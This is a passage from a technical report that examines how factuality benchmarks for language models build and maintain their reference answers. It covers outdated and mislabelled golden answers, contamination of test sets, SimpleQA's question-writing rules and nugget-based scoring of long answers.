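Suppose ChatGPT summarises a report as "Mayor Resigns After Spending Inquiry". Many mayors have resigned after such inquiries, so a model may write accurately about a different one. The pipeline may then ask when the mayor resigned and find the original mayor's date in the article. ChatGPT will count the model's true statement as false unless it recognises from the keywords that the article is about someone else.

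A web search would avoid this error because its questions and keywords come from the model's own text, so it can find the event the model described. This may be another reason why UFO separated models best on news when it used only search results and model knowledge. The paper has no test to distinguish this explanation from the one it gives, which is that the summaries and articles lack specific facts. One test would be to add names, places and dates to the titles and see whether the articles become more useful.

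### Why MS MARCO's two sources may agree

The order of MS MARCO's two sources made little difference, so Huang and colleagues conclude that either source can replace the other. For this kind of task, they suggest using the documents without collecting human-written answers.

However, the answers and passages are not independent, because annotators wrote the answers from the passages they were given. *Are Large Language Models Good at Utility Judgments?* (Zhang, de Rijke and colleagues, 2024) used 3,121 of the dataset's questions, which had an average of only 1.1 selected passages each. An answer based mainly on one passage will agree with it, and will usually be wrong if the passage is wrong.

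The annotators chose these documents, although Huang and colleagues call them "user-clicked", which suggests that search engine users did. A designer who skips the human-written answers would also lose the annotators' selection of useful passages, and would need another way to choose them. The experiment supports using either source once an annotator has produced both, but it gives less reason to expect documents collected without an annotator to work as well.

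### Discriminative power is not accuracy

A metric can separate models reliably without measuring factuality. On Natural Questions, Bing Chat's outputs averaged 137 tokens and ChatGPT's 398. A metric that only counted tokens would probably separate the two in nearly every sample, so its minority rate and proportion of ties would both be close to zero. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) had already found that always preferring the longer of two answers was a strong baseline, and took this as a sign that existing automatic metrics were brittle.

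Sakai, whose work UFO cites for its test, also warns that discriminative power shows how consistent a metric is, but not whether it measures what the designer wants to measure. Sakai (2007), in *On Penalising Late Arrival of Relevant Documents in Information Retrieval Evaluation*, counts the pairs of systems with a statistically significant difference, whereas UFO counts wins and ties without a significance test. This difference may matter little in practice, since he reports that his method gives very similar results to earlier, less formal ones.

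The factuality scores show why accuracy needs a separate test. The table gives the average TruthfulQA scores for FacTool and for UFO with all available sources.

| Model | UFO | FacTool |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 0.717 | 0.664 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.692 | 0.610 |
| ChatGPT | 0.662 | 0.700 |
| Bing Chat | 0.649 | 0.594 |
| LLaMA-7B | 0.630 | 0.560 |
| LLaMA-13B | 0.597 | 0.564 |

UFO and FacTool graded outputs to the same questions, but UFO ranked Vicuna-13B first and ChatGPT third, while FacTool ranked ChatGPT first. Better discriminative power doesn't show which ranking is right. UFO's scores also correlated only weakly with the other metrics' scores, with a Pearson correlation of 0.26–0.30 for FacTool and 0.27–0.28 for FActScore, depending on the sources. The metrics use different evidence, so perfect agreement would be surprising, but correlations this low mean that one metric's scores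 can't validate another's.

The 2024 paper does not compare its results with human judgements of whether the outputs were true. The abstract of the 2026 version reports "moderate consistency with human annotations" without giving a figure. This is some evidence that the newer system measures factuality, but it does not show that the joined golden answers were accurate or that the 2024 ranking of sources was correct.

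*OpenFactCheck* (2024) tests automatic checkers more directly. It combines four collections of claims and longer texts that people have labelled for factuality, then calculates each checker's precision, recall and F1 against those labels. The test covers only the verification step, so it would not detect errors in how UFO extracts facts from an output. Still, the same approach could show whether adding HotpotQA's documents makes UFO's verdicts less accurate or merely brings the models' scores closer together.

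The results also depend on old models. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that updating ChatGPT would change the pipeline's cost and effectiveness. A current model would probably extract answers more accurately and encode more facts, which could change how much the human-written answers and documents add.

### The case for reusing old material

Huang and colleagues argue for reusing older datasets mainly because of cost. Collecting human-written evidence for a new task can be extremely expensive, whereas the older datasets are public and ready to use. If a cheaper source distinguishes between models just as well, a designer may not need to pay for new answers.

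Having people check long outputs directly is also expensive. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) cites an estimate of $4 per response and gives this cost as its reason for not doing human validation. At that rate, checking UFO's 7,200 outputs would cost $28,800, and each additional model would cost $4,800. A designer can instead collect golden answers once and reuse them for every later model.

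UFO also used about 10% fewer ChatGPT tokens than FActScore and took about 20% less time. In most settings it used up to about 10% more resources than FacTool, but Huang and colleagues report that it separated the models better.

The savings are a good reason to reuse the material, but they don't depend on joining it into one string. *RAGChecker* (2024) starts from similar material but asks GPT-4 to combine the best short answers and their passages into a single long answer. A second program then checks the new answer against the passages, and the designers keep it only if they support every claim. This avoids repeated answers and most of the irrelevant text, although an error in a passage can still end up in the golden answer.

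Another option is to keep the answer and the documents separate. *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) gives an LLM judge the golden answer and its supporting evidence, and the judge decides whether the output is consistent with them. The paper reports that the judge's labels closely match human labels. Unlike an overlap score, such a judge can reject a response for one wrong date even if the rest closely follows the document's wording.

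## Outdated and wrong golden answers and their effect on rankings, 2025–2026

Golden answers can become wrong when the facts change after annotators record them, and a better judge or a longer reference doesn't fix this. SelfAware, a benchmark released in 2023, gives China as the most populous country, but by 2025 the correct answer was India. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) measured how often golden answers were outdated in SelfAware and four other benchmarks, including Natural Questions and TruthfulQA.

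### Finding the answers that had changed

The study had three steps:

1. **Pick the time-sensitive questions.** The language model Qwen2.5-14B judged each question three times, and the majority verdict counted. A question was time-sensitive if it had a checkable factual answer that could change.
2. **Retrieve current answers.** On 18 and 19 July 2025, a program searched Wikipedia for each answer. If Wikipedia didn't have it, the program broke the question into two to four smaller ones and searched Google, up to 15 times, until Qwen2.5-14B judged the evidence sufficient. Only 22.3% of the answers came from Wikipedia.
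3. **Compare the answers.** Eight language models answered the same questions. An LLM judge then decided which of the model's answer (M), the golden answer (G) and the current answer (C) stated the same fact.

The researchers calculated three measures over the N time-sensitive questions in each benchmark:

Dataset drift score = (questions where G ≠ C) / N

Evaluation misleading rate = (questions where M = C and M ≠ G) / N

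Temporal alignment gap = (questions where M = C) / N − (questions where M = G) / N

The first metric measures how many golden answers no longer match the retrieved answers. The second measures how often a model loses credit for an up-to-date answer. The third is positive if the model agrees with current facts more often than with the golden answers.

All three figures are shares of the time-sensitive questions, which are a small part of each benchmark. The last column of the table gives the drift score as a share of all questions in the benchmark.

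| Benchmark | Questions | Time-sensitive | Drift score | Share of the whole benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 11,313 | 2.22% | 37.05% | 0.8% |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 13.76% | 63.78% | 8.8% |
| Natural Questions | 7,830 | 10.19% | 24.19% | 2.5% |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 19.58% | 36.88% | 7.2% |
| SelfAware | 2,475 | 11.15% | 28.26% | 3.2% |

On Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini lost credit for a current answer on about 192 of the 798 time-sensitive questions, a misleading rate of 24.06%. Those 192 are 2.5% of all 7,830 questions. On TruthfulQA, it lost credit this way on 37 questions, or 4.5% of the benchmark.

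In the published reviews of the paper, one reviewer calculated the whole-benchmark shares and argued that the effect was small for three of the five benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues replied that these shares understate the problem, because only time-sensitive questions can cause this kind of error. The reviewer's figures are the right ones for judging how far an overall score could move, while those from Jiang and colleagues are more useful for judging whether a model's answers about current affairs are right.

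The share of time-sensitive questions is uncertain. In *Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?*, Pletenev, Marina and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise questions whose answers change, and it labelled 18% of the questions in Natural Questions as such. One of their examples is "what city is the next winter olympics in", for which the golden answer is Beijing. They give the 2025 answer as Milan, but that also became outdated after the February 2026 Games, and the next host is the French Alps.

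### How reliable the drift figures are

Three people checked 105 of the retrieved answers and judged 89.52% accurate, with only moderate agreement (kappa about 0.6). The implied error rate of 10.5% is large compared with a drift score of 24%. If the same rate held for Natural Questions, about 84 of the 798 retrieved answers would be wrong. In the worst case, all 84 would be among the 193 apparent disagreements, and the true drift score would be about 14%. The same calculation lowers the drift score for TruthfulQA from 36.88% to about 26%.

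The program could also miss outdated golden answers. The instructions for judging the evidence allowed information that was "not the most recent", so the program could retrieve an old answer that matched the old golden answer.

Qwen2.5-14B, which selected the time-sensitive questions, also made mistakes. In a check of 150 questions, it found every time-sensitive one, but about one in six of those it selected was not time-sensitive. A disagreement on such a question can't come from a change in the facts. The golden answer may have been wrong from the start, or the question may have several correct answers.

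Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. On the time-sensitive part of Natural Questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the current answer 36.97% of the time and the golden answer 23.93%. Since 24.06% of its answers matched only the current answer, 12.91% must have matched both and 11.02% only the golden one. The golden and current answers must therefore differ on at least 35% of the questions, well above the reported 24.19%.

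BoolQ's drift score of 63.78% fails a similar check. GPT-4o-mini's answers matched both the golden and the current answer on 60.67% of BoolQ's time-sensitive questions, so the golden and current answers can differ on at most about 39%. The drift scores for BoolQ and Natural Questions are identical to the shares of current answers reported for Qwen2.5-14B on those benchmarks, which suggests a copying error. TruthfulQA's figures pass the check for all eight models. If the other Natural Questions figures are right, at least 3.6% of that benchmark's golden answers disagreed with the retrieved answers.

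The tested models date from July 2023 to October 2024. Apart from GPT-4o-mini, they were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Newer models were trained on more recent text and often have a search tool, so they probably give current answers more often and lose more credit where the golden answer is outdated. More golden answers will also have gone out of date since July 2025. But the share of credit a model loses this way can't exceed the share of outdated answers in the benchmark.

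BoolQ consists of yes/no questions, each with a Wikipedia passage. Without the passages, GPT-4o-mini's alignment gap was 4.44 percentage points in favour of current facts. With them, it was 14.89 points in favour of the golden answers, and six of the other seven models also moved in that direction. Jiang and colleagues conclude that outdated passages mislead models. But BoolQ tests reading comprehension, so models are supposed to answer from the passage.

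### How outdated answers can reverse a ranking

In this invented case, a benchmark has 1,000 questions, of which 48 have outdated golden answers.

| | Right on the other 952 | Current answer on the 48 | Old answer on the 48 | Truly right | Scored as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 860 | 40 | 0 | 900 | 860 |
| Model B | 840 | 0 | 40 | 840 | 880 |

Model A answers 60 more questions correctly than model B but gets credit for 20 fewer, because A gets no credit for its 40 current answers while B gets credit for its 40 outdated ones. Each model's remaining eight answers match neither the current nor the outdated answer.

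A ranking reverses in this way when the worse model's lead in old answers exceeds the better model's lead on the sound questions. Here those leads are 40 and 20 questions. If A had led by 50 on the sound questions, it would still have ranked first, though by only 10.

Real models differ less sharply than A and B. Jiang and colleagues correct a model's overall accuracy by adding its alignment gap multiplied by the time-sensitive share of the benchmark. This correction raises GPT-4o-mini's score by 1.3 points on Natural Questions and 3.1 on TruthfulQA, and lowers Llama-3-8B's by 0.4 and 1.5. GPT-4o-mini would therefore gain 1.7 points relative to Llama-3-8B on Natural Questions and 4.5 on TruthfulQA. Shifts of this size can reverse the order of two models only if their scores are close.

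### Random errors and systematic ones

Suppose instead that the 48 faulty golden answers were spread at random and that neither model matched them. Each model would lose about 4.8% of its correct answers, so A would score about 857 and B about 800. A's lead would shrink only from 60 to 57. Random errors lower every score by a similar proportion, although chance could still reverse the ranking of two models only a few questions apart.

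Systematic errors in golden answers distort rankings more than random ones because some models are more likely than others to repeat them. A model may repeat them because its training data is older, because it learned the annotators' habits from the dataset's training questions, or because it has seen the test answers.

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) studied label errors in widely used test sets and estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average. According to the summary in *BigO(Bench)* (2025), correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the full ImageNet and CIFAR-10 image sets. Rankings changed only when the researchers increased the share of images that had originally been mislabelled. When that share rose by six percentage points, the small model ResNet-18 overtook the larger ResNet-50 on the corrected labels, because the larger models had learned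 to reproduce systematic errors in the training labels. This suggests that a few per cent of faulty answers will usually not change the ranking of clearly different models, although image labels don't go out of date as answers about officeholders do.

### Finding suspect items from models' answers

Checking every golden answer by hand is slow. Land and Bikel instead looked for suspect items in the pattern of right and wrong answers from 114 models. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In their version, the probability that a model matches the official answer is:

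P = c + (d − c) × σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve, and a sets how steep the curve is. The values c and d are the probabilities for very weak and very strong models.

d should be close to 1 for a sound item, because a strong enough model will nearly always find the right answer. If the official answer is wrong, stronger models should match it less often. The researchers fitted each item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0, and flagged the item if the second fit explained the answers better.

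This process flagged 874 of 20,986 items. GPT-5.4, which was also one of the 114 models, then reviewed the arguments for and against each official answer. It judged 81% of the flagged items to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones.

Land and Bikel then read every strongly flagged item themselves, except those from GPQA Diamond, a set of expert-written science questions. They found three main causes:

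- **Mechanical rules for making the labels.** In one benchmark, the "better" response to a request for a program was a single sentence that restated the request. The rejected response contained working code.
- **Errors from an earlier dataset.** One question asks how many apples Marin and Nancy eat in 30 days if each eats four a day. The official answer, copied from GSM8K, is 150. The correct answer, 240, isn't among the options.
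- **No single best answer.** In the multiple-choice version of a mathematics dataset, all 16 strongly flagged items had two options that meant the same thing.

The method can't score an item that every model answers the same way. The researchers found 27 items on which all the general-purpose models disagreed with the official answer, and checked them by hand. They judged that 22 were mislabelled and the other five were a matter of preference.

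The method can also flag items whose answers are correct. It flagged six GPQA items, which the researchers assume are correctly labelled because experts had checked them. Weaker models seemed to guess on these items, while stronger ones chose the same plausible wrong option. TruthfulQA could cause similar false alarms, since its questions misled larger models more often than smaller ones in 2021. A person should therefore check each flagged item before changing its answer.

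Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, also used response patterns to choose items for experts to review. Across nine benchmarks, up to 84% of the items they flagged were faulty. They had a language model check items first to reduce the experts' work.

Neither audit covered Natural Questions or HotpotQA. The approach should work on them if enough models' graded answers are available. It may be especially good at finding outdated answers, because newer models tend to be stronger and better informed about recent changes. It becomes less reliable with fewer models. In Land and Bikel's tests, the share of genuine errors among the top 100 items fell from 98% with all 114 models to 71% with seven.

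### One wrong answer in three benchmarks

The audit traced one wrong answer through several datasets. The question asks how far a hawk's prey travels along a curved path after the hawk drops it. The original dataset, SciBench, gives the correct answer, 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro turned this into a ten-option multiple-choice question and marked 198.7 metres as correct, although 209.1 was also an option.

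JudgeBench, which tests LLM judges, then used MMLU-Pro's answer to decide which of two responses was better. One response gave 198.7 metres and the other 202.7. Both are wrong, but a judge gets credit only for preferring the first. Checking JudgeBench against MMLU-Pro would not have revealed the error, because the two agreed. Finding it required a comparison with SciBench or a new calculation.

When a benchmark is built from older datasets, as UFO was, its designers could apply later corrections if they kept the source item's identifier and collection date with each copied answer.

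### Test answers in training data

The datasets in this report are public, so models may have seen the golden answers during training. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) searched Google for multiple-choice questions together with their answers and used GPT-5 to judge whether the same item appeared in the results. This method found 47% of the TruthfulQA items it was used to check. The share that is online is probably higher, because the method missed many items that people found with ordinary search engines.

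Finding a test question on the web does not prove that a particular model learned from it. On TruthfulQA, the ten tested models averaged 76% on the items found online and 78% on the others, so exposure gave no visible advantage. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, they averaged 85% on the items found online and 75% on the others. Both comparisons involve different questions, and the items found online may have been easier or harder than the rest.

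When Balepur and colleagues removed the exposed items from all 12 benchmarks they studied, the ranking of the ten models stayed the same. This suggests that exposure did not affect the order, though it could still have raised all ten models' scores. Removing badly written items did change the ranking, moving Gemini 2.5 Pro from third to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched training text for benchmark test items. They split each item into overlapping 50-character pieces and counted it as exposed if at least 80% of the pieces occurred in the text. In one large web collection used for training, they found 40.1% of SQuAD's test items and 27.7% of MMLU's. For reading tests such as SQuAD, whose passages come from Wikipedia, they searched for the passage instead of the question. A model trained on the passage has an advantage,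 but it may not have been trained on the question or the golden answer. The study did not test Natural Questions, HotpotQA or TruthfulQA.

Heavy exposure to test sets can raise scores. *Gaperon* (2025), which presents a family of French and English models, reports a substantial effect from deliberately adding complete test sets late in training. It suggests that exposure this heavy is unlikely to happen by accident.

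Wrong golden answers can help detect whether a model has been exposed to test data, because a model is unlikely to give a wrong answer that stronger models reject unless it has seen that answer before. In tests of preferences between responses, Land and Bikel found that Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect labels, while similar models agreed with 38%. The cause could be exposure to the test data or training tuned closely to these benchmarks. Outdated answers are weaker evidence of exposure, since a model can also learn them from old news articles.

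### What repairs cost

The easiest fix is to drop time-sensitive questions. This would remove about 800 items from Natural Questions, and the benchmark would no longer test whether a model knows about recent changes.

A designer can keep an outdated question and its old answer by adding a date. HotpotQA's text comes from a copy of Wikipedia made on 1 October 2017, so a designer could easily add "as of October 2017" to its questions. But the questions would then test whether a model remembers the past. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) gives each question a year and links to source pages. It also has to record whether those pages are still accessible.

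Writing new dated questions takes more work. *LLMLagBench* (2025) uses 1,713 questions based on news reports, about seven per week covered. Its designers kept 58 of 325 candidates from the BBC and 43 of 200 from CNN, or about one in five.

Regular updates can be cheap if a program does them. Jiang and colleagues put the cost of retrieving current answers to the 798 time-sensitive Natural Questions items at $49.53, or about six cents each. But at their measured accuracy, replacing every golden answer with the retrieved one would add about 84 wrong answers. It is safer to use the program only to find where the two answers disagree and have people settle those cases. Each update also creates a new version of the test, so designers must rerun older models before comparing them with newer ones.

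Human re-annotation can correct every kind of error, but it is slow. At the original annotators' average of 80 seconds an item, one person would need about 174 hours to re-annotate all 7,830 Natural Questions items, or about 18 hours for just the time-sensitive ones. Annotators would take longer if they had to search the web for current evidence.

Repairs can also introduce new faults. Balepur and colleagues estimate that the share of items with more than one correct option rose from 10% to 22% when MMLU-Pro's designers added machine-written wrong options to MMLU. They also asked GPT-5.2 to rewrite TruthfulQA items to remove writing errors. The share with at least two errors fell from 97% to 64%, but 56% of the rewritten items contained a new error.

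Designers who update an answer can keep the old one too. *ViAdminShift* (2026), a benchmark about Vietnam's 2025 administrative reform, stores the answers from before and after it. The benchmark also includes administrative units that the reform left unchanged, which shows whether a model's errors come from the change or from poor knowledge of the subject. In the invented case above, storing both answers would show that model B gave the old answer in 40 of its 48 errors on the outdated questions.

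## Other ways to build the reference, 2024–2026

UFO joined existing answers and documents. Other researchers have written new questions under strict rules, listed the facts a long answer should contain, started from sentences with citations, or rechecked an old dataset by hand.

### SimpleQA's rules for a single, lasting answer

OpenAI's SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, describe the rules that its human question writers followed:

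- **One answer:** "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could mean Chicago or a law firm, so the writer had to ask "which city" or "which company".
- **No change over time:** A question about a television character's partner had to name the season. Writers could not just add "as of 2023", which the researchers considered contrived.
- **Evidence:** The writer had to link to a web page that supported the answer.
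- **Difficulty:** At least one of four answers from OpenAI's models had to be wrong.

A second person then answered each question without seeing the writer's answer. The researchers kept a question only if ChatGPT judged that the two answers matched and the second person agreed that the answer was indisputable and would not change. The two people's sources also had to come from at least two different websites.

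To estimate how many faults remained, Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the finished questions. ChatGPT marked 56 of these answers wrong. The researchers read all 56 and attributed 15 to mistakes in ChatGPT's grading and 13 to the third person, who had sometimes misread a source. The other 28 were due to a fault in the question or golden answer, so they put the error rate at about 3%.

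Some of these questions were ambiguous, such as one that asked for the distance between two cities without saying whether by road or by air. For others, reputable websites disagreed on the answer, as they do about when Richard Nixon retired from the Naval Reserve. Still others had two correct answers. John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, for example, appeared at the Pacific National Exhibition in both 2014 and 2015.

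This check would miss a mistake that all three people copied from the same source. That could easily happen, because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

### What SimpleQA Verified removed and corrected

Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) reduced the set to 1,000 questions in *SimpleQA Verified*, partly because it was repetitive. For example, 119 of the original questions were about when Colombian municipalities were founded. The table shows each step and how it affected Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score, which combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on those attempted.

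| Step | Questions left | F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove near-duplicates | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions whose source websites restrict AI companies' use of their content | 1,855 | 55.0 |
| Balance the topics and types of answer | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and those with conflicting sources (non-numeric answers) | 1,117 | 56.1 |
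| Remove questions with conflicting sources (numeric answers) | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Accept a range for numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models got right | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Most of the removed questions had nothing wrong with their golden answers. Only 145 were removed for ambiguity or conflicting sources, but they made up 11.9% of the 1,218 questions left at that stage, about four times the original error estimate.

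The two figures are not directly comparable. In the earlier steps, Haas and colleagues preferred to keep questions that three leading models had all answered incorrectly. Like HotpotQA's filter for hard questions, this preference probably raised the share of faulty questions among the 1,218.

The researchers also corrected some answers, including dates that were more or less precise than the question required. The original grader required numbers to match to the last significant figure. For example, the golden answer to a question about how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282. The new rule accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365, so an output of 8,333, which was wrong under the old rule, is now correct.

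Small counts must still match exactly, but the grader allows an error of about 1% for medium-sized numbers and 5% for very large ones. This raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points on the same questions. The rule can also be too loose. One question asks for "the exact number" of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, yet the grader accepts some answers that are off by more than 100,000.

The main drawback of this method is the labour it takes. Every question needs at least two people, and SimpleQA Verified discarded 77% of the questions produced this way. Haas and colleagues did the later checks themselves and report no error rate for the final 1,000 questions.

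The memory test in the FACTS benchmarks follows similar rules, but Cheng and colleagues started from questions that many users had shown interest in. They also allowed questions to include a date, as in "Who was the US president in 1995?"

### Scores on SimpleQA Verified

In September 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score, 55.6, followed by GPT-5 with 52.3. In December 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) reported an accuracy of 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, compared with 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Newer models have come out since, so the best score is probably higher now. Models with a search tool already had nearly perfect scores in 2025, so the benchmark is useful only for testing what a model remembers.

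As in the FACTS memory test, models differ in how often they decline to answer. Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of all questions correctly, compared with 50.9% for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4 attempted just over a third of the questions, but when it did answer, it was right about as often as GPT-5 (54.1% and 53.8%).

Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes an attempt to remove differences in how often models decline to answer. Epoch, a research organisation that runs the benchmark itself, found that Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 2%. Since 27 August 2026, Epoch has told models that wrong answers carry no penalty and asked for their best guess. Among the retested models, the average share of declined questions fell from 15% to under 1%. Epoch withdrew the older scores because the new instruction can raise a model's accuracy even though its knowledge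 and the golden answers stay the same.

### Lists of facts for long answers

To check what a long output has left out, a benchmark needs a list of reference facts rather than a single short reference answer. These facts, also called nuggets, are small, checkable statements that a good answer should contain.

TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems, developed this method for question answering in 2003. Its 2024 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system finds documents and writes an answer from them, used the method again. Assessors list the nuggets for each topic, decide which nuggets each system's answer contains, and score the answer by how many it covers.

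In *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could both create nuggets and match them to answers. For comparison, human assessors created nuggets with some automatic help and matched them by hand. The automatic and mostly manual scores correlated strongly across 21 topics and 45 sets of system outputs. This is good evidence that the automatic process can compare systems, but weaker evidence that the individual nuggets are right, because two different lists can rank the systems in the same order.

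FactRBench applies a similar idea to 1,096 questions. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, built its reference facts in two ways:

- **From people:** For 447 questions from four Reddit forums, including r/askscience and r/AskHistorians, a program extracted the facts from people's answers. Each question had at least two answers of 70 words or more with over 35 upvotes. The average was 64.17 reference facts.
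- **From models:** For 649 questions that users had put to chatbots, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1-405B each wrote an answer. A program split the answers into facts, checked each one with Google Search, and pooled those that the results supported. The average was 71.18 reference facts.

The paper gives both averages "per response", but the second set combines four responses, so they are presumably averages per question.

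The benchmark then calculates two scores:

Precision = supported facts in the output / all facts in the output

Recall = reference facts that appear in the output / all reference facts

Suppose an output contains 20 facts, all true, and 16 of these are among the question's 64 reference facts. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.25, and comparing it with the reference shows which 48 facts are missing. But a reader may not want all 64, so a short, helpful answer can have low recall. Liu and colleagues found that the models with the highest precision did not always have the highest recall.

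### Why pooling favours what current models say

In the pooled part of FactRBench, the reference includes only facts that appear in the output of at least one of the four models. If an important fact is missing from all four outputs, no other model loses credit for omitting it.

A model that knows more than the four can even do worse. In this invented case, the pool contains 71 facts:

| | True facts in the output | Of these, in the pool | Recall |
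|---|---|---|---|
| Model similar to the four | 40 | 35 | 0.49 |
| Newer model | 60 | 30 | 0.42 |

The newer model gives 20 more true facts but has lower recall, because half of its facts are missing from the pool.

A model that contributed to the pool also has an advantage when tested, because the reference includes its own supported facts. Llama 3.1-405B was both a contributor and one of the 12 models tested. Liu and colleagues report that closed models, whose weights are not public, tended to have higher recall than open ones. Three of the four contributors were closed models, which may explain part of this result.

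The problem is greater when only one system supplies the facts. In *Clarify-Then-Search*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a search agent called WebDancer once on each of 518 questions, extracted a fixed list of nuggets from each answer and its evidence, and weighted each nugget from 1 to 3 by importance. This suits their purpose of measuring how much of its original result WebDancer can recover from a vaguer question. If such a list were used as a general reference, a system would get no credit for a correct fact that WebDancer missed on its run.

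Human answers avoid this dependence on models, but they have gaps too. A Reddit expert may leave out a basic fact that everyone in the discussion already knows. Upvotes also don't guarantee that an answer is true, and the researchers seem not to have removed unsupported claims from the Reddit answers.

### Errors and costs in extracting facts

Splitting text into facts can change its meaning. Liu and colleagues had four people check 451 facts that an earlier program, SAFE, had extracted from models' answers. The four judged 12.68% of the facts incomplete, and about half of those had lost a condition. One answer included the claim that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE extracted the fall in price but left out the condition about demand.

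To reduce such errors, three language models look for incomplete and missing facts, and a model then rewrites the incomplete ones and adds the missing ones. Liu and colleagues report that this leaves 19.2% fewer incomplete facts than the best competing method. If SAFE's rate fell by the same proportion, about one fact in ten would still be incomplete, or around seven in an average pooled list.

The questions can also be unsuitable. *FACTORY* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined FactBench, the collection from which FactRBench took its chatbot questions. In FactBench's hard section, 16% of the questions contained words such as "best" or "top", which suggest that they ask for an opinion. One question asked for the latest 50 versions of the Linux kernel, a list that soon goes out of date. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o and a human check to remove questions with many legitimate answers, but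 a question with only one answer can still become outdated.

Human checking would catch more of these faults, but it is slow. In the FACTORY study, people needed about 12 minutes to check the claims in one sentence. At that rate, checking four 20-sentence answers to a single question would take 16 hours.

### Questions from cited Wikipedia sentences

Many Wikipedia sentences come with a citation, so an editor has already linked the claim to a source. Do, Taleka and colleagues (2026), in *IRB*, used these sentences to generate questions automatically:

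1. **Extract the claims.** A program finds sentences with citations and splits them where the citations occur. A language model rewrites each part so that it makes sense alone.
2. **Check the sources.** The program downloads the cited pages, and a language model decides whether each page supports the claim. Only claims with at least one supporting page remain.
3. **Choose the answer.** A language model turns the claim into a small graph of linked facts, and the program hides one name, which becomes the golden answer.
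4. **Write the question.** A language model writes a question from the rest of the graph, then checks whether it has only one answer.

Some questions combine two claims. Others contain a deliberate error, such as a wrong surname, and their golden answer is "False-premise question".

The second step was necessary because a "non-negligible portion" of the claims had no support in the downloaded text, although Do and colleagues give no figure. They found that this was usually because a website was offline, a page loaded only part of its text, or the source was a video or sound recording, and rarely because an editor had made a mistake. The filter therefore discards many claims that are probably true, but each remaining golden answer comes with a document that a language model has checked. This makes the dataset more suitable for testing agreement with a source.

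The program produced 1,838 questions from 2,000 Wikipedia articles in 16 hours for about $18, or one cent each. The researchers sampled 1,000 for their benchmark. Two students both judged the same 200 questions, discussed any disagreements, and accepted 189 (94.5%). Of the 11 rejected, ten were malformed, usually because of an error in the graph, and one had several correct answers.

The program's use of relative dates could cause more faults as time passes. It replaces some dates with phrases such as "9 months ago", counted from 29 September 2025, to prevent models from finding the answer by matching words. It also creates false premises by changing the interval. For an event on 30 November 2024, "1 year 4 months ago" was false on the reference date but became true at the end of March 2026. Anyone who reuses these questions has to give the model the reference date.

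### Pooling old and new answers in QUEST-LOFT

Pooling can also help repair an old dataset, as long as people check the pooled answers. QUEST is a set of questions generated from Wikipedia's category names, such as "Action comedy films from Taiwan or comedy films about martial arts from China". Each question has a set of golden answers. A later benchmark, LOFT, reused 100 of the questions for testing, with a small collection of passages about 328 films, books and other subjects.

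Scales, Schärli and Bousquet (2025), in *Evaluation of retrieval-based QA on QUEST-LOFT*, noticed that many apparent mistakes by their systems were really faults in the golden answers. Some golden answers had no clear support, and some correct answers were missing. For each question, they gathered the old golden answers and every answer that their systems had given. They checked each one by hand against the supplied passages, the full Wikipedia page and other websites, and gave it one of three labels:

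- **Match:** the answer clearly fits the question, and a system that omits it loses recall.
- **Debatable:** there are good arguments on both sides, so the answer has no effect on the score.
- **No match:** the answer clearly does not fit, and a system that includes it loses precision.

For novels about families set in Boston and New England, *The Scarlet Letter* is a match and *A Case of Need* is a debatable one. A system that lists both gets the same score as one that lists only *The Scarlet Letter*. Natural Questions, by contrast, counted debatable answers as golden answers.

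At least three questions ended up with no clear match. For "Swiss Films about stalking", the researchers rejected *One Way Trip 3D*, a golden answer in the original dataset, and labelled *The Deadly Game* debatable.

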